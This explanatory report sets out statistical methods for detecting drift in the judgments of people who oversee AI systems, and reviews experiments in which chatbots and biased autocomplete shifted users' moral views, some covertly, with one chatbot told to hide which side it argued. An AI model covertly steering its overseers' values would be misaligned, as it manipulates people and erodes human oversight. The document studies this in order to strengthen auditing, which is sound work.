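### A comparison group

An auditor can account for influences such as the season and the news by having people who do not work with AI judge the same cases on the same dates as the overseers. Subtracting this comparison group's average change from the overseers' average change removes any shift that affects both groups equally. If the overseers' ratings fell by an average of 0.5 points and the comparison group's by 0.3, the estimated effect of the work is −0.2 points.

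The comparison group brings its own random variation, though. With *m* people in it, the variance of the difference is:

2 × (person/*n* + error/(*nk*)) + 2 × (person/*m* + error/(*mk*))

With 50 overseers, a comparison group of 50 other people, and 30 cases, the threshold is 0.20 points, less than half the 0.42 without the comparison group. If there were no shared shifts, the comparison group would instead raise the threshold from 0.14 to 0.20. A comparison group is worth using when the shared term is larger than the noise that the comparison group adds, as it usually will be for large groups. For one overseer, subtracting the average change of 50 other people lowers the threshold only from 1.10 to 1.03.

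The subtraction works only if both groups would have changed equally without AI, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. It can fail when something happens to one group alone, such as a new manager telling all the overseers to be stricter. According to *Inference with few treated units* (2025), a comparison between one exposed group and one unexposed group measures the true effect plus the difference between the shocks specific to each group. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that such shocks do not "wash out when averaging over many units".

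Suppose a quarter (0.005) of the shared variance is specific to each group and so does not cancel. The threshold then rises from 0.20 to 0.34, and adding more people cannot bring it below 0.28. Several teams of overseers at different sites, each with its own comparison group, would be better than one large team, because shocks specific to each team can average out. The best option would be for the developer to randomly assign new staff within the same office to AI work or other work.

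### The overseer who reversed 30 of 200 verdicts

The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no verdicts, such as those of the overseer who reversed 30 out of 200 after six months. If ordinary variation reverses 15% of verdicts, the expected number of reversals is 200 × 0.15 = 30, the same as the number observed. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 5, so anything from about 20 to 40 reversals is within two standard deviations and consistent with ordinary variation.

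The direction of the reversals is more informative. If the overseer has a fixed chance of blocking each action, reversals in the two directions are equally likely, whether the case is close or clear, so 30 reversals should split roughly like 30 coin tosses. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √30 ≈ 5.5, so a difference of more than 1.96 × √30 ≈ 10.7 in either direction would be unusual. Because the counts add up to 30, their difference must be even, and the smallest unusual split is 21 to 9.

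Statisticians call this the McNemar test. It ignores cases with matching verdicts. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions in 9,595 scenarios with no real change. The "exact" version, which many textbooks recommend for small samples, gave false alarms only 2% of the time on average, although it was supposed to allow 5%, so it also misses more real changes. They recommend the "mid-*p*" version, which subtracts half the probability of the observed split from each tail and had a false alarm rate that never exceeded 5% in those scenarios. For a split of 21 to 9, the exact version gives a probability of 4.3% and the mid-*p* version 2.9%. For 20 to 10, they give 9.9% and 7.1%, so neither would raise an alarm.

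This test is useful because the auditor does not need to know the overseer's normal reversal rate, which varies widely between people and cases. Someone who wavers on everything will reverse more verdicts, but still in both directions. The test depends on other assumptions, however.

One assumption behind the threshold of 11 is that reversals are independent, but a change in the overseer's mood can shift many verdicts in the same direction. Suppose 150 of the 200 cases are close, and mood typically changes the chance of blocking them by 5 percentage points between the two dates. That alone would typically produce an excess of 7.5 verdicts in one direction. The standard deviation of the excess would rise to √(30 + 7.5²) = 9.3, and the threshold would rise to about 18.

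The symmetry can also fail if an overseer becomes more careless. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency was biased in one direction. If the same is true within one person, an overseer who is merely more tired in July may reverse more verdicts in one direction than in the other.

The auditor must also not use the January verdicts to choose which cases to repeat. Suppose an overseer blocked 100 of 1,000 actions in January and, by chance alone, would allow 30 of those in July and block 30 of the other 900. The total blocked would still be 100. But if the auditor repeats all 100 blocked actions, because they are rare and interesting, and only 100 of the others, the expected result is 30 reversals towards leniency and about three towards strictness. This imbalance looks like severe drift but is due to regression to the mean.

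Testing companies have the same problem when they rescore old exam answers to see whether their raters have become stricter. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) simulated this for tens of thousands of combinations of conditions. The usual test worked when the rescored answers had the same mix of scores as the original exam, but it gave far too many false alarms when they included equal numbers from each original score. Auditors who need extra rare cases can collect a second rating on the first occasion and compare July's ratings with the second ratings, separately for each original score. In the simulations, this kept false alarms at about 2% or below on average, whichever way the answers were chosen.

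### Changes that an audit would usually catch

An audit can miss real drift even if its threshold limits false alarms. The probability that a test detects a real change of a given size is its statistical power. If an overseer's true change is exactly as large as the threshold, the power is only 50%, because noise will push the measured change below the threshold half the time.

Researchers often aim for 80%. For that, the true change must be larger than the threshold by another 0.84 standard deviations of the measured change, since 80% of a bell curve lies above that distance below its center. The true change must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations instead of 1.96. That means multiplying every threshold by about 1.4:

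- One overseer with 30 cases would need a true change of about 1.6 points.
- The group of 50 with a comparison group would need 0.29 points.
- The overseer with 200 verdicts would need a real net change of about 16, even if mood played no part.

So a developer cannot detect a half-point change in a single overseer with 30 cases on two dates. The developer has to test more often or settle for detecting changes in the group as a whole.

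### Many overseers at once

A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for one test but not for hundreds. *A comparative analysis of aspatial statistics for detecting racial disparities*, which examines cancer deaths in different areas, notes that ten independent tests at this level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. An audit of 100 overseers would almost certainly produce at least one, and five on average. If the developer repeated the audit every quarter, about 20 overseers a year could face questions about changes that never happened.

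The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 100 overseers, each test then has a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, and the threshold for 30 cases rises from 1.1 points to 1.9. An auditor can instead limit the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly. With a limit of 10%, an auditor who flags ten overseers should expect about one of the flags to be a false alarm.

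British hospital regulators have done this on a much larger scale. In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2011) describe a system that could monitor death rates for about 1,200 groups of patients in each of 160 hospital trusts, nearly 200,000 series in all. They found that keeping false discoveries below 10% usually led to a cut-off near *p* = 0.001, so they fixed it there, which was easier to explain to the public than a cut-off that changed with the data.

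A strict cut-off misses more of the overseers who have drifted. In the earlier example, 5 of 100 overseers had drifted, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate caught four of them but wrongly flagged about five others. With a cut-off of 0.001, the test would wrongly flag someone in only about one audit in ten, but it would catch only one or two of the five.

The auditor can do better by using the 5% cut-off as a first screen, retesting everyone it flags, and keeping only those who have changed in the same direction both times. About three of the five then remain, and a false alarm survives only about once in eight audits. These figures hold only if the errors in the two tests are unrelated. If the auditor compared new July answers with the same January answers, an odd day in January would distort both comparisons. To avoid this, overseers could judge two separate sets of cases on different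 days in January, and the auditor could save one set for the second test.

The hospital regulators also treat an alert as a reason to look further. Between August 2007 and July 2008 they had 85 alerts and pursued 42 with the hospitals, after checking whether record-keeping or unusually ill patients explained the rest. The Mid Staffordshire hospital trust repeatedly blamed its alerts on how it coded its records, but an investigation later found lasting excess deaths and many organizational failures. Innocent explanations are also common. When a team tested whether statistics could have exposed Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed more than 200 patients, many other doctors also had apparently high death rates, often because they looked after elderly people in care homes. Similarly, an overseer might look unusual because they review the worst conversations.

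Shared shifts complicate all of these corrections. If a news story makes everyone stricter in July, dozens of overseers may exceed the threshold at once. Subtracting the group's average change from each person's change removes the shared shift, but also any drift that all the overseers share. Spiegelhalter and colleagues distinguish between comparing a hospital with its own past and comparing it with other hospitals. An auditor of overseers needs both kinds of comparison, as well as a comparison with the unexposed group.

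### Repeated audits

Checking the same overseer repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely. Four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one. The chance is somewhat lower if all four audits use the same January answers, because their errors are related. If the auditor plans four audits in advance, a simple solution is to allow each a false-alarm rate of 1.25%, which raises the threshold for 30 cases from 1.1 to 1.4 points.

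Continuous checking needs a different method. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied AI judges that developers use to score other AI systems. A falling score might mean that the system being scored has become worse, or that the judge's provider has changed the judge without notice. To tell which, Li had the judge regularly rescore 200 "anchor" items with fixed human ratings. Changes in the system being scored cannot affect these items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings changes, the judge must have changed.

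Li then compared ways of monitoring the gap. A common method repeats an ordinary 5% test each time a new score arrives. In simulated runs where nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on another. In Li's alternative, the auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and repeatedly bets part of it that the gap has moved. If the gap has not moved, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the auditor checks. This method gave false alarms in about 3% of runs. It detected a real, unannounced change of version in 97% of runs on the first dataset and 83% on the second, typically after about 500 items.

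Overseers could rate anchor cases too. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) recommends that people who label text relabel a small fixed set at the start of each batch, as an early warning. But people, unlike an AI judge with no memory between items, may recognize the cases. A change in the product can also affect how people rate old cases, because they judge partly by comparison with what they have seen recently. A change in the gap would therefore show that an overseer's judgments have changed, but not that the overseer's values have.

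### Slow changes

Drift may be too gradual for any single audit to detect, especially if each audit is compared only with the one before. An overseer who becomes 0.2 points more lenient every quarter would pass every time and be 1.6 points more lenient after two years. The auditor should therefore compare every audit with the first ones.

Control charts, which engineers developed to monitor factories, make better use of a series of results. They separate what *Statistical Process Control* calls "common cause" variation, which is part of the normal process, from "special cause" variation, which comes from outside it. Omar applied them to people who rate exam performances in *Statistical process control charts for measuring and monitoring temporal consistency of ratings*. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, compares each period's result with fixed limits. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds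 up small deviations in the same direction.

To make a CUSUM chart, the auditor divides each month's deviation from the baseline by its standard deviation, which gives a score *z*, and picks the size of shift to look for, *δ*. Each month:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + *δ* × (*z* − *δ*/2))

With *δ* = 1, a month adds to the total only if *z* is above 0.5. The total can't fall below zero, so an overseer cannot build up credit in good months that would hide a later change. Spiegelhalter and colleagues mention 3 as a common level for a warning and 5 for an alarm. In this example, positive scores mean greater leniency:

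| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | 0.4 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| CUSUM total | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

No single month comes near 1.96, but the chart gives a warning in month 7 and an alarm in month 9. If nothing had really changed, one overseer's total would reach 5 about once in 930 months, but 100 overseers would together produce a false alarm about every nine months.

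Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, measured how quickly CUSUM and Shewhart charts detect a change. They set each chart to give about one false alarm per 10,000 patients. When a complication that normally affects 10% of patients rose to 15%, the CUSUM chart took 330 patients on average to detect the rise and the Shewhart chart took 400. When it rose to 20%, the CUSUM chart took 70 and the Shewhart chart took 200. If the same rates applied to verdicts, an auditor who hid 40 old cases in each batch of work would need about eight batches to detect a rise from 10% to 15% with a CUSUM chart.

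This works only if the baseline is accurate. If the baseline comes from January and the overseer was unusually strict that month, every later month will look slightly lenient, and the chart will climb steadily even though nothing has changed. An auditor should use several sessions for the baseline. Seasonal cycles can also push the total up for months at a time, unless the auditor first subtracts the comparison group's results.

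### Changes that matter

Whether a change is detectable and whether it is important are separate questions, and De Vet and colleagues complain that medical researchers often confuse them. The minimum detectable change depends on how noisy the scores are. The minimum important change depends on what patients or doctors care about, so it can't be calculated from the noise. Researchers usually estimate it by asking patients how much better they feel. If "slightly better" counts as important, the minimum important change tends to be about one standard error of measurement. If patients have to feel "much better", it is about two and a half. Both are smaller than the minimum detectable change for one person, which is 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, standard errors. Many questionnaires therefore can't detect a change in one patient that the patient would value.

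The importance of a change in overseers' ratings depends on how it affects the AI systems. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and an overseer blocks every action rated above 5. If the ratings fall by 0.3 points, the share of blocked actions falls from 31% to 26%, so five more actions in every hundred get through. A developer might well find that unacceptable, although 0.3 points is far below the threshold for any individual overseer.

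The same shift may matter less in training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models, which learn from people's preferences and then guide the training of other models. Systematic shifts in the ratings barely affected the reward models' accuracy, while random labels lowered it more. Accuracy on one benchmark was 80% when a quarter of the labels were random, 72% when three-quarters were, and 53% when all of them were, where chance is 50%. Uniform shifts may have had little effect because they leave the order of the answers the same. But value drift need not be uniform. An overseer who becomes lenient only about deception changes which answers are rated higher, and the tests of uniform shifts and random labels do not cover that.

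### When no change appears

If an audit finds no significant change, the overseers' judgments may be stable, or they may have changed and the audit was too weak to detect it. People often overlook the second possibility. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten psychology journals. They estimate that in 76 to 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant result, researchers wrongly took it to mean that there was no effect.

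The hidden repeats in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* show that a nonsignificant result can be weak evidence that a rater's standard stayed the same. One rater kept the same label on 67 of 80 repeated examples. Only two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, and an exact McNemar test gave *p* = 0.5. With only two changes, the test can't give a lower value, and it needs at least six in the same direction to fall below 0.05. The same rater called 5.6% of new examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which the rater labeled on a different day. The rater's standard may have changed, or the difference may be chance, and the repeats can't settle which.

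To show stability, an auditor needs an equivalence test. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the standard method, called two one-sided tests. The auditor first decides which changes would be too small to matter, such as those between −0.3 and +0.3 points. One test checks whether the data rule out a true change above +0.3, and the other checks whether they rule out one below −0.3. If both changes are ruled out, the auditor can treat the judgments as stable for practical purposes. Equivalently, the auditor can check whether the 90% confidence interval (the measured change plus or minus 1.645 standard errors) lies entirely within the limits.

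Suppose three audits each measure a change of 0.05 points, which none of them can distinguish from zero:

| Audit | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion with limits of ±0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer, 30 cases | −0.87 to 0.97 | Inconclusive |
| 50 overseers, 30 cases | −0.30 to 0.40 | Inconclusive |
| The same, with 50 people for comparison | −0.12 to 0.22 | Stable on average |

The second audit could not have shown stability even if the measured change had been zero, because its interval is wider than the limits. The third audit is just about large enough, with a 78% chance of showing stability if there were truly no change. But it measures only the average, so opposite changes in different overseers could cancel out.

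The auditor must set the limits before seeing the results, since almost any audit can show stability if the limits are wide enough. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing them on the smallest effect of interest. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, where 9 millimeters on a 100-millimeter scale is the smallest change at which patients say they feel slightly better rather than the same. Nobody has yet established such a figure for overseers. A developer could start by deciding how many more harmful actions it would accept, as in the example of five extra actions in a hundred.

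An equivalence test can also show that a statistically significant change is too small to matter. With enough overseers and a good comparison group, an auditor might measure a shift of 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from 0.05 to 0.15. That shift would be real but well within the equivalence limits.

### Thresholds by design

The table uses the assumed values from the examples: a standard deviation of 2, a retest correlation of 0.70, and variances of 0.02 for shared shifts, 0.10 for personal shifts and 1.10 for errors in single ratings. An auditor should replace these with measured values. Figures are in points on the seven-point scale, except in the last row, which gives the excess of reversals in one direction.

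| Design | Threshold if all errors are independent | Threshold with personal and shared shifts | True change found 80% of the time, with these shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer, 1 case | 3.0 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| One overseer, 30 cases | 0.55 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| One overseer, 30 cases, cut-off of 0.001 | 0.93 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| One overseer, 200 cases | 0.21 | 0.98 | 1.4 |
| 50 overseers, 30 cases | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
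| 1,000 overseers, 30 cases | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 50 overseers and 50 others, 30 cases | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| The same, if a quarter of the shared variance is specific to each group | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| One overseer, 200 verdicts, 15% reversed | 11 | 18 | 26 |

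## How shifts after conversations with AI compare with the noise

In several experiments from 2026, people's moral judgments changed after they talked or wrote with an AI system. Some of these shifts look large compared with ordinary variation, but researchers can mistake noise for persuasion, just as auditors can mistake it for drift. How much to trust each result depends mainly on whether the AI pushed in a direction chosen at random or one based on the participant's first answer.

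### A chatbot that argued against the first rating

Teng and colleagues recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. The conversation was about the act in four rounds and about a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats, in the other four. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts once more.

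The participant's first rating determined what the persuasive chatbot argued. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency by raising points such as the pressure on the wrongdoer or how easily the harm could be undone. If it was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness and emphasized foreseeable harm and alternatives the wrongdoer had neglected. At exactly 5, it picked a side at random. It had instructions never to reveal which side it was arguing.

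Of the people who returned, 26 had experienced persuasion in both directions. Their average ratings were:

| Conversation | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. The shifts had not faded after two weeks, whereas an earlier study found that conformity to other people's opinions lasts no more than three days. Teng and colleagues suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer because a chatbot can tailor its arguments precisely.

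### Regression to the mean

People who give an unusually high or low score tend to score closer to average the next time, which is called regression to the mean. Suppose a participant usually rates the manager's favoritism 6, but gives it 4 on some days and 8 on others. The chatbot argues for strictness if they happen to answer 4, and for leniency if they happen to answer 8. Two weeks later they are back at 6 in both cases, and the researchers record a two-point success even if the chatbot didn't persuade them of anything.

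The size of this effect depends on the retest correlation, *r*:

expected second rating = mean + *r* × (first rating − mean)

The lower *r* is, the further extreme ratings move back toward the mean on average, from not at all when *r* is 1 to all the way when *r* is 0. The 47 people who came back had an average first rating of 6.06. With an assumed *r* of 0.70 and no persuasion, ratings that began at 7.49 would fall to 6.06 + 0.70 × (7.49 − 6.06) = 7.06, and ratings that began at 3.19 would rise to 4.05. On these assumptions, regression to the mean accounts for about four-fifths of the observed fall and almost three-fifths of the observed rise.

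| Assumed retest correlation | Expected rating after starting at 7.49 | Expected rating after starting at 3.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.21 | 3.77 |
| 0.70 | 7.06 | 4.05 |
| 0.60 | 6.92 | 4.34 |
| 0.50 | 6.78 | 4.63 |
| **Actual rating after two weeks** | **6.97** | **4.67** |

A retest correlation of about 0.63 would explain the whole fall, but it would have to be as low as 0.48 to explain the whole rise. Nobody has published the retest correlation for these eight acts. The nine-question scale in *Moralized Rationality* reached 0.77, and single ratings are usually less consistent than a combined score. Teng and colleagues chose acts that a pilot group had rated near the middle of the scale, and people may rate those less consistently.

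The calculation also assumes that the average and spread of ratings would have stayed the same for two weeks, that extreme ratings move back toward the mean in proportion to their distance from it, and that 6.06 is the right mean for these 26 people. The last assumption is doubtful. People normally had to rate at least one act below 5 to be among the 26, so this group was probably more lenient than the rest, and its ratings in the neutral rounds averaged only 5.40. If 5.40 is the right mean, the high ratings should have fallen to 6.87 without persuasion, and the low ratings should have risen to 3.85. The high ratings fell slightly less than that, which would leave no sign of lasting leniency, while the low ratings rose 0.8 points more. Regression therefore explains the lasting leniency more easily than the lasting strictness.

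### The team's check for regression

Teng and colleagues considered and rejected this explanation in their supplement. They divided the ratings from the neutral rounds into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Nobody had tried to change these ratings, so they should show how far such ratings move on their own.

Immediately after the chats, ratings had moved significantly toward both strictness and leniency in the persuasion rounds, but not in the neutral rounds. The difference between persuasion and neutral rounds was clear for strictness (*p* = 0.008) and borderline for leniency (*p* = 0.045). People still remember their first answer after five minutes, so regression to the mean can hardly explain the change, and the conversations probably moved ratings at once. Some of that movement may come from thinking about the act for five minutes rather than from the chatbot's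 arguments, because participants in the neutral rounds spent that time on another subject.

The team then compared ratings given just after the chats with ratings given two weeks later. Among people who had neutral chats, ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. Ratings from people who had persuasive chats stayed about the same, and the researchers concluded that the persuasion had lasted.

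That conclusion does not follow. Consider these invented averages:

| Ratings that began above 5 | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Neutral chat | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 |

Here the persuaded ratings fall at once and then hold, while the neutral ones hold at first and fall later. Both of the team's tests could give the reported results in this case, even though persuasion makes no difference after two weeks. When neutral ratings fall and persuaded ones do not, the gap between them narrows. To find out whether any gap remained, the team would have to compare the change from the first rating to the third in both conditions, and the supplement does not report that comparison. For low ratings, the later changes did not differ significantly between the conditions, but that test included only about 20 people.

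The study's main measure, a "persuasion index", compares the first ratings with the third, but it treats the two conditions differently. It divides each change by the first rating. After a persuasive chat, any move in the chatbot's direction counts as positive, so a fall from 8 to 6 scores +0.25 if the chatbot argued for a lower rating. After a neutral chat, the same fall scores −0.25. Regression to the mean therefore raises the index after persuasive chats, while falls and rises partly cancel after neutral ones. After two weeks, the index was 0.158 for persuasive chats and 0.030 for neutral chats, and regression could have produced some or all of that difference.

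Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. These ratings didn't fall significantly when the chatbot argued for leniency, so it isn't clear that people who called an act less immoral also became more forgiving.

### Random assignment to opposed chatbots

Random assignment avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on people's first answers. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, asked 124 people to judge 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots, chosen at random, and judged them again. One chatbot argued from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and the other argued from outcomes. Two weeks after the discussion, everyone judged the dilemmas alone again.

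The researchers scored the answers by a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published in 2013. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm. In the other ten, a similar act would not be worth it. Someone who cares only about outcomes rejects the harm only when it isn't worth it, while someone with a firm rule against harm always rejects it. The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer with probability *U*. When it does not, a rule against harm leads them to reject the act with probability *D*:

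- share of acts rejected when the harm is not worth it = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*
- share of acts rejected when the harm is worth it = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second share from the first gives *U*, and dividing the second share by 1 − *U* gives *D*. For example, a person who rejects nine of the ten acts that aren't worth it and five of the ten that are has a *U* of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a *D* of 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. If one verdict changes, so that the person rejects six instead of five, *U* drops to 0.3. One person's scores are therefore noisy, but the researchers compared averages for groups of 60 and 64.

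| Chatbot and score | Before | After the discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based chatbot: rule score | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based chatbot: outcome score | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based chatbot: rule score | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based chatbot: outcome score | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

These are averages on the study's own scale, where individual scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.75 to 1.15. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by *d* = 0.90 on the rule score and 0.98 on the outcome score. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

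Regression to the mean cannot easily explain these differences. Random assignment gave both groups a similar mix of unusually high and low first scores (their averages differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations), so both should regress equally. Practice with the dilemmas should also affect both equally, and any shift common to both groups cancels out when they are compared. Individual variation does not cancel completely, but in groups of this size it would rarely produce a difference of more than about 0.35 standard deviations. Dropouts could still bias the comparison if the two chatbots drove away different kinds of people, since 34 of the 160 people who started missed at least one session.

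Everyone talked to one of the two chatbots, so comparing the groups can't show how far either chatbot moved people. A difference of 0.53 standard deviations could mean that each chatbot moved its group by about a quarter of a standard deviation in opposite directions, or that one moved its group by about half a standard deviation and the other had no effect. The averages suggest that each chatbot mainly raised the score it argued for, but without a group that talked to neither, we can't tell how much those scores would have changed anyway.

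Lyu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 274 Americans, including a group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with that group, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot had rule scores 0.77 standard deviations higher and outcome scores 0.75 lower, while those who talked to the outcome-based chatbot had outcome scores 0.67 higher. The researchers measured everyone only once, in the same session, so these differences show only the immediate effect. Their two-week follow-up compared the two chatbots with each other but had no untreated group.

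In that experiment, people also rated their agreement with 11 policies they had not discussed with a chatbot, including compulsory organ donation and mandatory vaccination. The researchers estimated that the increase in rule scores lowered agreement with most of the policies by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. This estimate assumes that stronger rule-based thinking caused the drop. They assigned people to chatbots at random, but not to rule scores, so something else that the chatbot changed might be responsible.

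The effect faded in the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, where the gap between the groups shrank by about 40% on the rule score and 25% on the outcome score within two weeks. In the study by Teng and colleagues, the effect seemed to grow, with ratings continuing to move in the chatbot's direction, but the further change was not significant. Regression to the mean would produce this contrast, because it pushed ratings in the chatbot's direction only in the Hong Kong study. Differences between the chatbots or the cases might also have contributed.

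### Writing assistants and counterarguments

People can also change their opinions while an AI system helps them write. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on public issues. As some of them typed, a biased assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words that they could accept by pressing one key.

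In the first experiment, everyone wrote about standardized tests in education. Those who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions, and it was larger than among people who only read a list of the same arguments. Random assignment again rules out regression as the cause. But the researchers asked for opinions only once, after the essay, so they could not observe how often people changed sides on their own.

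In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The control group saw no biased suggestions, so it provides the kind of retest an auditor needs. Dolan reports that the group's attitudes did not shift overall. Counting the people in it who switched sides would show how often opinions on moral issues such as the death penalty reverse over several weeks without biased suggestions.

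Most participants did not notice the influence. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. The researchers measured opinions only shortly after the writing, so nobody has tested whether the shift lasts.

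In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) counted how many people reversed their moral judgments. They asked 130 people in Japan whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five, once by diverting a trolley and once by pushing a man off a footbridge. An experimenter then reminded each person of their answer and played a video in which ChatGPT appeared to write an argument against it. When participants answered again after reading the argument aloud, 32% reversed their judgment in the trolley case and 37% did in the footbridge case.

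Everyone in this study heard a counterargument before answering again, so we can't tell how many would have reversed without one. Since the argument always opposed the first answer, every chance reversal counted as persuasion. In the experiment by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 8 to 20% of people reversed their judgments on sacrificial dilemmas on their own. If the same share had done so here, the counterarguments would account for 12 to 24 percentage points of the reversals in the trolley case and 17 to 29 in the footbridge case. Their effect may well be larger, because people who have just heard their own answer repeated to them are less likely to change it by accident. But people may also take an objection followed by the same question as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

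People were more likely to reverse on a dilemma if they had found it difficult and, in the trolley case, if they had been less confident in their first answer. General trust in AI and experience with chatbots made no significant difference. In the kidney studies, most reversals that happened without any argument were also on close cases. Some of the people Tamura and colleagues count as persuaded might therefore have reversed anyway.

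### Persuasion next to ordinary variation

These results are easier to compare in standard deviations. Teng and colleagues report a *d* of 1.04 for the lasting fall in ratings and more than 2 for the lasting rise. Those figures are hard to compare with effects on a full range of ratings, because ratings that all begin on one side of the midpoint have an unusually small spread. In the pilot study, single ratings of the same eight acts had a standard deviation of about 2.4. By that measure, the fall was 0.22 standard deviations and the rise 0.61. Subtracting the regression to the mean expected with a retest correlation of 0.70 and a mean of 6.06 leaves a fall of about 0.04 and a rise of about 0.26.

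| Influence | Shift in the average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Passing disgust | 0 to 0.1 |
| Season, for loyalty, authority and purity | Up to 0.23 |
| New wording of a case | 0.22 to 0.50 |
| Persuasive chatbot after two weeks, less expected regression (Teng and colleagues) | 0.04 towards leniency, 0.26 towards strictness |
| Difference between opposed chatbots after two weeks (Lyu and colleagues) | 0.53 and 0.73 |
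| One chatbot compared with none, in the same session (Lyu and colleagues) | 0.67 and 0.77 |

The effects that Lyu and colleagues found are larger than those of mood or season and at least as large as those of a typical change in wording. However, the two-week figures combine the effects of two chatbots that influenced people in opposite directions, and overseers who work with one system would be influenced in only one direction. If each chatbot contributed half, its lasting effect would be about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, similar to the effect of rewording the cases.

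An auditor would probably miss a shift of this size in one person. With a standard deviation of 2.4 and a retest correlation of 0.70, one person's rating of one act has to move by about 3.7 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Even the full 1.5-point rise in the Hong Kong study is smaller than that. In the seven-point examples used earlier, a shift of 0.35 standard deviations would be 0.7 points. That is below the threshold of 1.1 for one overseer with 30 cases, but more than three times the threshold of 0.20 for 50 overseers with a comparison group. This conversion is rough and probably overstates the shift in points, because scores that combine 20 dilemmas tend to vary less than single ratings, which makes each standard deviation worth fewer points.

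If the differences between the two chatbots' groups kept fading at the rate of the first two weeks, they would halve every 18 days on the rule score and every 33 days on the outcome score, leaving less than 3% of either after six months. More might survive, because persuasion often fades quickly at first and then more slowly. Still, an audit in July would be unlikely to detect the effect of one conversation in January. An influence that overseers met every day might not fade this way, because each day's work could renew it.

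### Deliberate persuasion and routine oversight

None of these experiments followed people who oversee AI systems. The Hong Kong chatbot had instructions to change a particular rating, and the writing assistant took one side of a debate. Most systems under review are not designed to change their overseers' views, and the overseers' job is to look for faults in what they read. Overseers may also read thousands of outputs on different subjects that pull their judgment in different directions, so much of the influence may cancel out.

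*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, similarly cautions that the persuasive effects it found may depend on the assistant having opinions. More neutral tools might still capture writers' attention and encourage them to settle for whatever text is at hand, but the study's strongest implications are for opinionated tools.

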